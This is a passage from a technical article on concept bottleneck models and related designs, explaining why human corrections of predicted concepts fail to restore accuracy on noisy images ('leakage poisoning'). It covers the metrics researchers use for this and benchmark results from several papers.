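A CEM-like model scores the image as 4c − 2 + r(x), and on training images r lies between −0.5 and 1. When c is corrected to 1, the score on familiar images is always between 1.5 and 3, so the corrected concept determines the label. Testing corrections only on familiar images would therefore not reveal a problem.

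Now suppose noise makes r equal to −3. The correction adds 4 points, as in the CBM, but this only moves the score from −5 to −1, so the label is still wrong. The last row of the table shows the other kind of failure, in which r is zero but the two vectors have become so similar that the correction adds 1 point instead of 4.

| Model and image | Score before correction | Score after correction | Label after correction |
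|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, any image | −2 | +2 | A |
| CEM-like, familiar image | −2.5 to −1 | +1.5 to +3 | A |
| CEM-like, noise makes r = −3 | −5 | −1 | B |
| CEM-like, noise makes the vectors similar | −2 | −1 | B |

Noise could just as easily have made r equal to +3, and then the model would have answered A without any help. With two classes, a random shift may help as often as it hurts. But with 200 bird species, the right one has to outscore 199 others, so arbitrary shifts in all the scores are far more likely to give one of the others the highest score.

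### What noise does to a CEM's representations

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the bottlenecks that a CEM produced for clean and noisy bird photographs. They used t-SNE, a technique designed to keep points that are close together in the original space close together on a plane. The clean and noisy images formed clearly distinct groups, even after the experimenters had corrected every concept.

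In similar plots for other models on CUB-Incomplete, the hybrid CBM's clean and noisy groups stayed apart after correction, like the CEM's, while the IntCEM's came closer together. The IntCEM also gained more from corrections on noisy images. This is likely due to its training, since it handles a correction in the same way as the CEM.

These pictures confirm that noise shifts the corrected representation systematically, but they cannot show how much harm the shift does. t-SNE does not reliably preserve the distances between groups, so a wide gap in the plot may be a small one in the original space. It also ignores the label predictor f. The effect of a shift on the label depends on how much weight f gives to the directions in which the vector moves, so a large shift may have no effect if those weights are zero, and a small shift can change the label if they are large.

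The results on the full set of bird concepts support this. With all 112 concepts corrected, the CEM was right on 98.8% of clean images and 96.1% of noisy ones. If the first picture came from that model, as its caption suggests, then a model with two clearly separate groups lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on noisy images.

A better test of the mechanism would replace the corrected vectors with constants and check whether accuracy recovers. ProbCBM does something close to this, because its corrections swap in a global embedding. On CUB-Incomplete, its fully corrected accuracy was 87.8% on both clean and noisy images. This is stronger evidence than the pictures, although ProbCBM also differs from a CEM in other ways.

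In the same experiment, concept predictions were less certain on noisy bird images, where their entropy was markedly higher. Entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%, 0.47 for 10%, and 1, its maximum, for 50%.

This uncertainty indicates to the model that an input is unfamiliar. MixCEM, the remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, uses it to determine how much information from the input to keep. The uncertainty does not itself explain why corrections fail, since a correction removes it by replacing p_i with 1 or 0.

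### Can a model fill in missing concepts and still obey corrections?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that leakage poisoning reflects a trade-off. A model can make up for missing concepts after a correction only if it keeps some information from the photograph. But if that information can outweigh the corrections, they are unreliable on unfamiliar images.

On CUB-Incomplete, a small network given only the true values of the 22 concepts named the species correctly 87.6% of the time, which is an estimate of the best accuracy possible from the concepts alone. After corrections, the CEM scored higher on clean images, at 92.1%, so it must still have been using information from the photograph. On noisy images it scored 44.6%. This violates what the researchers call bounded intervenability, the requirement that a corrected model do at least as well as the corrected concepts alone would allow.

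In principle, the two aims are compatible, because a model could use r(x) on familiar images and ignore it on unfamiliar ones. In the example above, even a crude limit would work. If the model kept r within its training range of −0.5 to 1, noise could push it no lower than −0.5, and the corrected score would be +1.5. The limit would change nothing on familiar images. It would not help with two species that share every concept, because r determines the label there however small it is, but the concepts alone could not distinguish those species anyway.

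The measured results also suggest a tendency rather than a strict conflict. With all concepts corrected, MixCEM reached 96.6% on clean CUB-Incomplete images and 90.4% on noisy ones. The noisy figure is nearly three points above the estimate for the concepts alone, so the model apparently still drew some useful information from the noisy images while responding to the corrections. Some of the six-point drop from clean to noisy images may be unavoidable, since no design can recover a leg colour that the noise has hidden.

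Poisoning can persist even when the concept set is complete, so the need to fill in missing concepts can't be its only cause. On birds, poisoning nearly disappeared when the CEM had all 112 concepts, and it scored 96.1%. But on the animal dataset AwA2, whose 85 concepts are enough to identify every species, a fully corrected CEM scored 98.9% on clean images and only 44.8% on noisy ones. Missing concepts encourage a model to rely on its bypass, but a CEM can evidently learn to rely on one even when the concepts are sufficient. Nothing in its training objective discourages this as long as the labels on the training images are right.

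*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls leakage "benign" when one part of the representation holds the concept and a separate part supplies the information the concepts lack, but accepts that leakage under distribution shift is a legitimate concern. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this separation does not guarantee safe corrections. It constructs cases where the separation is arbitrarily close to perfect, yet inserting the true concept value increases the label error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

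A right correction could do harm even on a familiar kind of image. Suppose species A has a red breast and grey legs, and leg colour is not a labelled concept. The model is given a dim photograph of another species, which has a red breast and yellow legs. It fails to detect the red breast, misclassifies the legs as grey, and rightly answers "not A". A person then corrects the breast concept. The leftover information still indicates grey legs, so the model wrongly changes its answer to A.

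Verghese and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. A correction changes the concept values but leaves the remaining information fixed, which can produce a combination that was rare or absent in f's training data. The correction itself can then move the representation out of distribution, even if the photograph is ordinary.

The experimenters trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts to see how often corrections do harm in practice. Corrections did more harm when the set contained less information about the species. Penalizing the label errors that remained after full correction made the complete set of corrections helpful on average. But the label error still rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the random correction orders. The rises were small, and a further penalty on each harmful step cut the share of orders with a rise to 51.4%. Label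 accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%, so on ordinary photographs the models became safer to correct without losing the information that made them accurate.

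## How do researchers measure whether corrections still work?

Most studies use an intervention curve, which plots label accuracy against the share of concepts that an experimenter has corrected. The curve runs from the model's accuracy with no corrections to its accuracy with every concept corrected. Its slope shows how quickly corrections improve accuracy.

### Drawing and reading an intervention curve

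Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues pick groups of related concepts at random, insert the true values, and plot accuracy on the test images against the number of corrected groups. The random order keeps the result from depending on a rule for choosing concepts, since such rules can change the curve. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that performance on animal photographs rose more steeply when researchers first corrected the concepts with the least certain predictions.

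A person's answer would correct a whole group of values at once, so correcting by group gives the curve fewer, larger steps. CUB-Incomplete has only seven groups, and some contain more values than others.

To compare whole curves, researchers compute the area under each one, which amounts to the average accuracy along the curve. This average doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. On clean AwA2-Incomplete images, corrections lowered a plain CBM's accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6% and raised a ProbCBM's from 67.1% to 75.6%, yet the two areas were almost equal, at 72.4 and 71.8. Comparing only the two ends of a curve misses any changes in between. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), jointly trained CBMs that pass soft concept values became markedly less accurate partway through a series of corrections, dips that the paper attributes to leakage.

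Even the full curve doesn't separate three questions: whether corrections change the prediction, whether they move it towards the right label, and whether the corrected model is accurate enough to be useful. For example, the curve can be flat because the model never responds to corrections, or because corrections fix the label on a tenth of the images and make it wrong on another tenth.

### Does the prediction move?

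Accurate corrections are a weak test of whether a model responds to corrections when it already gets most labels right, because those labels can't improve. Deliberately wrong corrections avoid this problem. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Towards More Holistic Interpretability*, tested both kinds. Their plain concept bottleneck model came close to 100% accuracy when every concept was set correctly and fell almost to zero when every concept was set incorrectly. Their concept embedding model started at 76.2% on the animal dataset AwA2, rose only to 80.4% with all 85 concepts correct, and fell only to 55.6% with all of them wrong.

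The CEM classified more than half of the animals correctly even though every concept value was wrong, while guessing among 50 species would give about 2%. This supports the earlier suggestion that even the wrong vector carries information about the label. The size of the effect probably depends on how the model was trained, since accurate corrections raised the accuracy of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' CEM from 91.1% to 98.9% on the same dataset. Huang and colleagues caution that such a test shows how responsive a model is but does not directly measure leakage. No real animal has all 85 attributes reversed, so the label predictor f receives inputs far outside its training data.

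A model that responds more to corrections isn't necessarily more accurate, because it also passes people's mistakes on to the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a test of this on a synthetic task about robots, where a CBM was right 84.5% of the time without corrections. Correcting up to one uncertain concept per robot raised accuracy to 91.8% with perfect answers and 88.6% with an expert's answers. When the expert answered for every uncertain concept, accuracy fell to 86.0%. Answers from a language model made the CBM slightly less accurate than it was without corrections.

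A prediction can also stay the same even when a correction leaves no information from the input. *Measuring What Matters* points out that if a ProbCBM cannot detect a concept, it learns nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent", so a person's choice between them barely affects the prediction.

### Does it move towards the right label?

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define intervenability as the average reduction in label error that corrections bring:

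intervenability = E_(x,c,y)∼D [ E_c′∼π [ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ] ]

Here ŷ is the prediction before any correction, ŷ′ is the prediction after someone has replaced the concept values with c′, and the loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. The outer average is over inputs, with their concepts and labels, drawn from a data distribution D. The inner average is over edited concept values drawn from a distribution π, which determines which concepts change and to what. If π picks a random set of concepts and inserts their true values, the result is the standard test, with loss in place of accuracy. π can also represent a strategy that depends on the model's predictions. In a study with real users, their edits replace π.

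A positive value means that corrections help on average, but only for that D and that π. If D contains clean photographs, the value doesn't show whether corrections help on noisy ones.

Loss can also improve when accuracy doesn't. If a correction raises the right label's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 while another label has 0.5, the usual loss, −ln p, falls from 1.61 to 0.92, but the model still gives the wrong answer. And because the measure is the change from the uncorrected model, a model that starts out worse can show a larger gain. On clean CUB-Incomplete images, a full set of corrections added 23 percentage points to the plain CBM's accuracy and 18 to the CEM's, although the CEM was more accurate however many concepts were corrected.

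Verghese and colleagues look for harm in particular sets of corrections. If R_S is the average loss after someone corrects the set S, and R_∅ is the loss with no corrections, the harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

With π fixed on that one set and its true values, this is intervenability with the sign reversed. They also propose a stricter requirement, monotonicity, under which correcting one more concept never increases the average loss, whichever concepts a person has already corrected. Checking this fully takes a lot of computation, because the seven groups of CUB-Incomplete can form 128 sets and the 28 groups of the full bird dataset can form about 268 million. A curve built from random orders averages over many sets of the same size, so it can hide harmful sets when others of that size help.

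### Does it reach a useful accuracy?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' requirement of bounded intervenability applies to both partial and full corrections. After a person corrects any set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate, on any test distribution, as the best possible classifier that sees only the true values of those concepts. If the model is less accurate than that, the person would do better to ignore the photograph and predict the label from the corrected concepts alone.

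The best classifier picks the label with the highest probability given the concepts in a set S. Training a separate classifier for every set is impractical, since 22 concepts form more than four million sets. The researchers train one small network, with three hidden layers, to predict the label from the true concept values. During training, each value has a 0.25 probability of being replaced by 0.5, which teaches the network to treat 0.5 as "unknown". To estimate the line for S, they enter the true values for the concepts in S and 0.5 for every other concept.

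On CUB-Incomplete, this reference classifier scores 0.5% with none of the groups, which is chance level for 200 species. It scores 55.5% with 60% of the groups and 87.6% with all of them. A CEM on noisy images scores higher than the reference with none of the groups, at 6.8%, but far lower with 60% of them, at 29.7%.

If the network is a poor approximation of the best classifier, the baseline it sets is too low. A model that falls below this baseline still fails the test, because the best classifier would do even better than the network, but a model above it may only appear to pass, since it could still do worse than the best classifier.

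The estimate is least reliable on the left of the curve, where few concepts are known. Masking leaves three-quarters of the values visible on average. With 22 concepts, an example with three or fewer visible values would occur about once in 400 million, and the network trains on only about 360,000 examples. The estimate looks sound at the right end, since a fully corrected ProbCBM, which also uses only the concepts, scored 87.8%. For CUB and AwA2, simple counting could replace the network because all images of a species have the same concept values. The best classifier therefore picks the most common species among those that match the known values.

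A model can score below the reference classifier for reasons other than leakage. On CUB-Incomplete, a fully corrected plain CBM scored 79.6% and a fully corrected post-hoc CBM only 29.3%, although neither representation kept any information from the photograph. Their label predictors used the concepts less effectively than the reference classifier did.

### Noisy inputs, and which concepts to correct

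De Santis and colleagues make inputs unfamiliar by mixing them with random noise:

x̃ = (1 − θ)x + θε

The entries of ε come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At θ = 0 the input is clean, and at θ = 1 it is only noise. The experimenters then correct each misclassified concept with probability p_int, which they raise from 0 to 1, and leave the other concepts alone. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) later used the same formula at θ = 0.5. At high θ the test differs from real use, because the program inserts true concept values that no person could make out in the picture.

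De Santis and colleagues test on noisy inputs because models already get most concepts right on familiar ones, which leaves little for corrections to change. In one task, models decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the digit's identity as concepts. Every model got more than 99% of its concept values right.

That reason does not apply to their version of CelebA, which has seven concepts. The models predicted these with about 83% accuracy, so an average face had more than one wrong concept. Correcting the concepts still changed label accuracy little, and slightly lowered it for the CBMs. The concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", may carry too little information about the label, which combines hair colour, hair texture and sex.

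Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues overwrite every concept in a chosen group, whether the model had it right or wrong, so by the end of their curve, true values have replaced all the model's predictions. At the end of De Santis and colleagues' curve, no concept is on the wrong side of 50%, but the concepts that the model got right still have the values it computed from the noisy input.

Suppose an image contains ten concepts, and a CBM gives the right label only if their values add up to more than 8. Noise leaves seven of the values at 0.6, which still counts as correct because it is above 0.5, and pushes the other three below 0.5. Correcting only those three sets them to 1 and brings the total to 3 + 7 × 0.6 = 7.2, so the label is still wrong, whereas correcting all ten brings the total to 10 and gives the right label.

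The choice of protocol can change which model looks better. Suppose that when experimenters fix only a model's mistakes, a CBM classifies 60% of noisy images correctly and a CEM classifies 70%. When they correct everything, the CBM reaches 95%, but the CEM stays at 70% because its vectors depend on the image in both cases.

Differences in test protocol may also help explain why two studies disagree about ProbCBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, after full correction, it was equally accurate on clean and noisy CUB-Incomplete images. De Santis and colleagues found it less responsive to corrections than V-CEM, the remedy they propose, on four of their five datasets. In their test, the concepts that ProbCBM had predicted correctly kept vectors sampled from the noisy input. The datasets and the kind of noise also differed between the studies, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

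Fixing only mistakes is closer to how people work, though it assumes that they can spot the mistakes. It also gives more help to models that make more mistakes. When every mistake is corrected (p_int = 1), a model with eight wrong concepts receives eight corrections, and a model with two receives two. In the other protocol, every model receives the same number.

### Measuring the representation itself

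De Santis and colleagues also propose a score that requires no corrections, called Concept Representation Cohesiveness (CRC). For each concept, they split the model's vectors into two clusters, one for inputs where the model predicts the concept is present and one for inputs where it predicts the concept is absent. They then compute a silhouette score, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are:

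s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance between vectors in the same cluster, and b is the average distance between vectors in different clusters. CRC is the average of s over both clusters and all concepts. If all inputs with a red breast produced the same vector, and all other inputs produced a second vector, a would be 0 and the score would be 1. Large variation within a cluster brings the score towards 0.

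The table gives the scores on clean data. In MNIST addition, the model adds two handwritten digits. CEBaB contains restaurant reviews, and IMDB contains film reviews.

| Model | MNIST odd/even | MNIST addition | CelebA | CEBaB | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, one-layer label predictor | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CBM, two-layer label predictor | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
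| CEM | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ProbCBM | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.32 means that, in the CEM's representation, two CelebA faces with the same predicted concept value are on average about two-thirds as far apart as two faces with different values. In the CBM, which scores 0.73, they are about a quarter as far apart.

De Santis and colleagues take a higher score as a sign that a model will respond better to corrections on unfamiliar data, but the two are only loosely related. A CBM has one number per concept, so it scores close to 1 whenever its predictions are confident, even though small differences between those numbers may reveal information about the input. The score also leaves out the label predictor f, as do the t-SNE plots. It is computed from vectors before any correction, so ProbCBM scores about as low as the CEM, although a correction in ProbCBM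 replaces the vector with a constant. On IMDB, ProbCBM had a lower score than V-CEM but responded better to corrections.

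## How far do corrections restore accuracy in benchmark tests?

Most of the published figures come from the main experiment of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which compared seven existing designs on six image tasks. They built each model on a ResNet, a standard image network, already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further along with the rest of the model. The ResNet had 18 layers, or 34 for CelebA. They trained every model three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They chose settings such as the size of the concept vectors by the area under the intervention curve on validation images, so the choice did not account for noise.

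The salt-and-pepper noise overwrote up to 10% of the colour values in each test image. Each pixel has three colour values, so about a quarter of the pixels had at least one value changed. The experimenters then corrected groups of concepts in random order.

### Accuracy with no corrections and with all of them

Each cell below gives label accuracy in per cent with no corrections, then with every concept corrected. These are the results on clean test images:

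| Model | CUB | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2-Incomplete | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 71.0 → 98.0 | 56.5 → 79.6 | 87.5 → 99.5 | 76.3 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 89.3 | 24.2 → 40.2 |
| ProbCBM | 68.2 → 100.0 | 60.6 → 87.8 | 85.3 → 100.0 | 67.1 → 75.6 | 64.8 → 90.9 | 31.7 → 63.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 → 83.5 | 48.9 → 29.3 | 90.3 → 99.4 | 75.8 → 73.8 | 79.9 → 74.4 | 17.2 → 34.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8 → 88.1 | 70.7 → 77.2 | 90.6 → 99.7 | 89.6 → 97.0 | 79.9 → 75.0 | 15.4 → 27.9 |
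| Hybrid CBM | 73.7 → 98.1 | 72.1 → 87.5 | 88.2 → 99.5 | 89.4 → 92.4 | 79.1 → 83.6 | 35.4 → 36.4 |
| CEM | 76.7 → 98.8 | 74.4 → 92.1 | 91.1 → 98.9 | 90.1 → 96.7 | 80.1 → 90.6 | 34.9 → 54.8 |
| IntCEM | 73.3 → 99.9 | 72.6 → 96.1 | 89.5 → 99.6 | 88.7 → 96.8 | 78.5 → 92.5 | 36.9 → 68.8 |

These are the results on noisy versions of the same images. The bottom row shows the reference classifier, which takes only the true concept values as input.

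| Model | CUB | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2 | AwA2-Incomplete | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 14.4 → 98.0 | 5.4 → 79.6 | 16.0 → 99.5 | 15.4 → 69.6 | 35.4 → 89.3 | 10.7 → 40.2 |
| ProbCBM | 6.4 → 100.0 | 4.3 → 87.8 | 6.4 → 100.0 | 7.6 → 75.6 | 27.4 → 90.9 | 12.9 → 63.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 3.8 → 83.8 | 2.8 → 29.2 | 19.8 → 99.4 | 14.2 → 73.8 | 33.2 → 74.4 | 6.8 → 34.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 4.3 → 50.3 | 4.8 → 18.4 | 19.5 → 99.4 | 18.4 → 76.0 | 33.9 → 74.4 | 3.4 → 14.0 |
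| Hybrid CBM | 9.0 → 93.3 | 4.8 → 24.3 | 17.3 → 99.3 | 18.1 → 28.6 | 31.6 → 55.2 | 10.7 → 10.9 |
| CEM | 9.7 → 96.1 | 6.8 → 44.6 | 20.2 → 44.8 | 17.4 → 35.5 | 32.9 → 75.3 | 6.5 → 11.8 |
| IntCEM | 11.0 → 99.7 | 8.0 → 78.0 | 16.1 → 64.7 | 20.0 → 42.1 | 32.4 → 82.9 | 9.5 → 33.2 |
| Reference classifier | 100.0 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 91.3 | 54.8 |

Without corrections, no design named more than about 20% of the noisy birds, animals or faces correctly. With a full set of corrections, the CBM, the ProbCBM and the plain post-hoc CBM were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, apart from differences of up to 0.3 points in the post-hoc CBM. The architecture guarantees this match because the label predictor receives the same numbers in both cases, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

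The outcome was less predictable for the four designs that keep information from the image. After all concepts were corrected, a CEM was still less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, by 61 percentage points on AwA2-Incomplete, 54 on AwA2, 47 on CUB-Incomplete, 43 on CelebA, 15 on CIFAR-10 and under 3 on CUB with its full set of concepts.

The hybrid CBM on CelebA is the most extreme case of corrections failing to restore accuracy. Correcting all six concepts on the noisy faces raised its accuracy from 10.73% to 10.91%, or about six more faces out of 3,376. Corrections added only about one percentage point on clean faces too, which is unsurprising because 200 of the 206 bottleneck units are unlabelled.

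On the other tasks, the hybrid CBM had 50 unlabelled units. These made up 31% of its bottleneck on CUB and 37% on AwA2, and after full correction its accuracy on noisy images was above 93% on both. On the incomplete versions, they made up 69% and 85% of the bottleneck, and accuracy reached only 24% and 29%. CIFAR-10 is an exception to this pattern, with a share of only 26% but an accuracy of 55%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with small side channels can stay correctable despite leakage, and the results on clean images partly support this. Corrections added 15 points to the hybrid CBM's accuracy on clean CUB-Incomplete images, but noise removed most of that gain.

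Training also affects how much accuracy corrections restore. An IntCEM handles a correction the same way as a CEM, but after corrections it was more accurate on the noisy images of all six tasks. The lead was 33 points on CUB-Incomplete, 21 on CelebA and 20 on AwA2, but only 7 on AwA2-Incomplete. On the full set of bird concepts, the IntCEM was also slightly more accurate than the plain CBM.

The reference classifier is too weak on CelebA. A fully corrected ProbCBM receives only the six concept answers, and it classified 63.0% of the faces correctly, so the best possible classifier using only those answers must do at least as well. The reference scored only 54.8%, so a model could beat it without extracting anything useful from the noisy image.

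### With only some of the concepts corrected

Few people would correct every concept in a photograph, so accuracy after partial correction matters at least as much as accuracy after full correction. The next table shows the accuracy of five designs on noisy CUB-Incomplete images as the share of corrected concept groups rises.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
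| CBM | 5.4 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 49.5 | 64.4 | 79.6 |
| ProbCBM | 4.3 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 55.1 | 72.5 | 87.8 |
| Hybrid CBM | 4.8 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 24.3 |
| CEM | 6.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| IntCEM | 8.0 | 20.1 | 29.8 | 54.2 | 66.5 | 78.0 |

On the noisy bird photographs, the IntCEM was more accurate than the plain CBM until the last corrections, when it fell behind by less than two points. Someone with time to correct only a few concepts would have done better with the IntCEM, even though its vectors still depended on the noisy photograph. So a bypass doesn't always make a model harder to correct than a CBM. On noisy AwA2 images, however, the IntCEM reached only 36.4% accuracy with 40% of the concept groups corrected, compared with 71.7% for the CBM.

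A model's accuracy with all concept groups corrected can also overstate how well it responds to fewer corrections. On noisy AwA2, the hybrid CBM reached 99.3% and the plain CBM 99.5% when all groups were corrected. With 60% of the groups corrected, the hybrid CBM classified 69.7% of the images correctly and the plain CBM 93.6%. A person would have had to correct many more concepts in the hybrid CBM to reach the same accuracy.

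### Why do the bird and animal results differ?

With complete concept sets, a fully corrected CEM reached 96.1% accuracy on noisy birds but only 44.8% on noisy animals. The post-hoc CBM with a residual channel showed the opposite pattern, with 50.3% on birds and 99.4% on animals. Random variation between training runs is too small to explain these gaps, since the standard deviation over the three runs was about 2 points for the CEM on animals and about 10 for the residual model on birds.

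Missing concepts cannot explain the difference, because the reference classifier identifies every species in both datasets from the concepts alone. They do still matter, since every bypass design ended with lower accuracy on noisy images of both birds and animals when the experimenters cut the concept set. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to a controlled test, because the photographs and the architecture stayed the same. But removing concepts both gives the label predictor less information and leaves a person with fewer values to correct, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

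Measurements of leaked information do not settle the question either. Almudévar and colleagues found that the models they tested on AwA2 contained little surplus information, and that several models related to the CBM responded almost identically to corrections there. But their comparison of corrections did not include CEMs or noise.

CUB has 200 species and AwA2 has 50, so the correct class must outscore more alternatives in CUB. This difference fits the residual model's results but not the CEM's.

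A more promising explanation for the CEM is how much it can learn from the photographs alone. An ordinary network without concepts identified the species in 89% of the clean animal images and 71% of the clean bird images. AwA2 also has about 450 training images per species, compared with 24 for CUB. The label predictor may therefore have learned to rely more on the image content of the vectors for animals than for birds. The IntCEM's results fit this explanation, at 99.7% on noisy bird images and 64.7% on noisy animal images. But if the explanation were right, the hybrid CBM should have had the same difficulty with animals, yet it recovered to 99.3%.

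The residual model may have a different problem, because its concept scores were poor on birds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured their quality by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing. The post-hoc models scored 63% on the bird dataset CUB and 85% on the animal dataset AwA2, while a plain CBM scored 90% and 94%. Correct concepts also predicted the label less reliably on birds, where the version without a residual reached 84%, compared with 99% on animals. A disturbed residual term would therefore have outweighed correct concepts more easily on birds.

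Results on the other tasks partly support this account. On noisy images from AwA2, CIFAR-10 and AwA2-Incomplete, the residual version ended up as accurate as the plain one or slightly more accurate, so the corrected concepts evidently outweighed the residual. On CUB, CUB-Incomplete and CelebA, it ended up 34, 11 and 20 points less accurate. These results fit the account only loosely, because the concept scores were somewhat worse on CIFAR-10 than on CelebA.

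Tuning also selected a complexity penalty for the residual model that was 100,000 times larger on AwA2 than on CUB. In the plain version, this penalty shrinks the weights on the concept values. If it did the same here, corrections should have had less effect on AwA2 than on CUB, but they had more.

All of these explanations are conjecture, apart from the comparison of complete and incomplete concept sets. The paper doesn't discuss the reversal, and its intervention curves can't show which explanation is right. On noisy animals, the CEM gained only four to six points for each additional fifth of the concept groups corrected, while on noisy birds it gained 36 points as corrections rose from 20% to 40% of the groups. The small gains on animals could mean that leftover information outweighed the corrections, or that noise had made the vectors for "present" and "absent" too similar for a correction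 to matter. Measuring the distance between each pair of vectors could help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Noise on digits, faces and reviews

De Santis and colleagues found the same weakness in CEMs with different data, a different kind of noise and a different way of building the models. They passed images through a ResNet-34 and texts through a small language model that turns sentences into numbers, kept both networks fixed, and trained only the concept and label parts on their outputs. Their noise formula mixes the input with random numbers. This can't be done with words, so they presumably applied the noise to the numerical representations of the texts.

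The five tasks were telling odd digits from even ones, adding two digits, labelling CelebA faces, and predicting the sentiment of restaurant reviews (CEBaB) and film reviews (IMDB). The concepts for the restaurant reviews were good food, service, ambiance and noise level, and those for the film reviews included acting and storyline.

On clean data, the CEM was clearly more accurate than a CBM with a one-layer label predictor on three of the tasks. It scored 69.8% against 44.2% on addition, 64.5% against 49.8% on faces, and 80.1% against 63.7% on restaurant reviews. Adding a second layer to the label predictor raised the CBM's accuracy on addition to 68.6%, which closed most of the gap without adding a bypass. On faces, the second layer raised its accuracy to only 51.0%.

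When the experimenters added noise and corrected the resulting concept mistakes, the CEM's accuracy barely changed, while corrections still raised the CBMs' accuracy. De Santis and colleagues report these results as curves and don't tabulate the numbers. On clean digit pairs, the CEM's accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected more of its mistakes, as did every other model's, so the CEM can use corrections when there is no noise.

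This replication extends the finding to text and to models whose main network was never trained on the task. It provides less evidence about realistic changes in the data because, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, they tested only random noise.

### Why do the two papers disagree about ProbCBM?

In an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, ProbCBM was the most accurate existing design on noisy CelebA faces after full correction, 23 points ahead of the next best. However, De Santis and colleagues found that ProbCBM responded less to corrections than V-CEM on every dataset except IMDB.

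The difference in protocol is probably part of the reason, since De Santis and colleagues corrected only a model's mistakes. If heavy noise reduces a model to guessing and the concepts are evenly balanced, it will still be right about half the time, so correcting all its mistakes replaces only about half of its vectors.

The partial corrections in the other experiment show how much the uncorrected vectors can matter. On noisy CelebA faces, ProbCBM was right on 42.3% with 80% of the concepts corrected and on 63.0% with all of them corrected. On noisy birds with the full concept set, it trailed the plain CBM by 17 points with 20% of the concepts corrected and by 13 points with 40%, but had overtaken it by the time 80% were corrected. A test that stopped before replacing all the vectors would have missed most of ProbCBM's advantage.

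ProbCBM also seems to have had a weak label predictor in De Santis and colleagues' tests. It got only 27.3% of the clean digit additions right, compared with 69.8% for the CEM, although both predicted about 95% of the concept values correctly. De Santis and colleagues trained it with default settings, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned the sizes of its concept and class vectors and found that both were critical to its performance. On CIFAR-10, they also had to raise its learning rate tenfold to prevent severe underperformance.

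*Measuring What Matters* reports another possible cause. When ProbCBM could not detect a concept, it learned nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent". In one test, 87.5% of the robots were of the same type, and the detector did no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determined the type. Correcting up to one concept per robot raised a CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, but ProbCBM stayed at 87.5%, the score for always naming the common type. This cause is less likely in the tests by De Santis and colleagues, where ProbCBM predicted between 81% and 99% of concept values correctly on clean data, about as many as the other models, though these averages could hide a few concepts it could not detect. Separating these causes would require running a well-tuned ProbCBM under both correction protocols on the same data.

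### Blur, rotation and house numbers

Besides speckled images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested lower resolution, blur, and random rotation combined with rescaling on CUB-Incomplete and both versions of AwA2. When they shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, CEMs and IntCEMs were up to about 20 points less accurate than MixCEM. Such shifts can affect the accuracy of a CBM or a ProbCBM only until every concept has been corrected.

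A harder test replaced handwritten MNIST digits with photographs of house numbers taken from the street. Each sample contained 11 digits, and the models had to decide whether the digits added up to more than 25% of the largest possible sum. The models had concept labels for only five of the digits. A person who can read the house numbers should still get the same sum, but the colours, lettering and backgrounds are new to the model.

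If the digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, more than 99% of the samples have the label "yes", so a model could be highly accurate by always answering "yes". The researchers instead reported ROC-AUC, here the probability that a random "yes" sample scores higher than a random "no" sample. With all five concepts corrected, the CEM scored about 28 points below ProbCBM on the house numbers, and the IntCEM scored about 4 points below it. But the researchers found it very difficult to make CEMs work well on this task at all, so the change of images cannot account for the whole gap.

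### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Koh and colleagues found that a CBM made fewer errors than an ordinary network on TravelingBirds, a dataset in which the backgrounds are shuffled between training and test images. For example, a yellow-headed blackbird appears in front of an aircraft carrier in the training images and in a sauna in the test images.

This shift differs from noise because the backgrounds are familiar to the model. A sauna may have appeared behind some other species throughout training. The information that passes through a bypass could therefore look normal and still lead the model to predict the wrong species. Limiting the bypass to values seen in training would help against the extreme values caused by noise, but it would not be enough against this shift.

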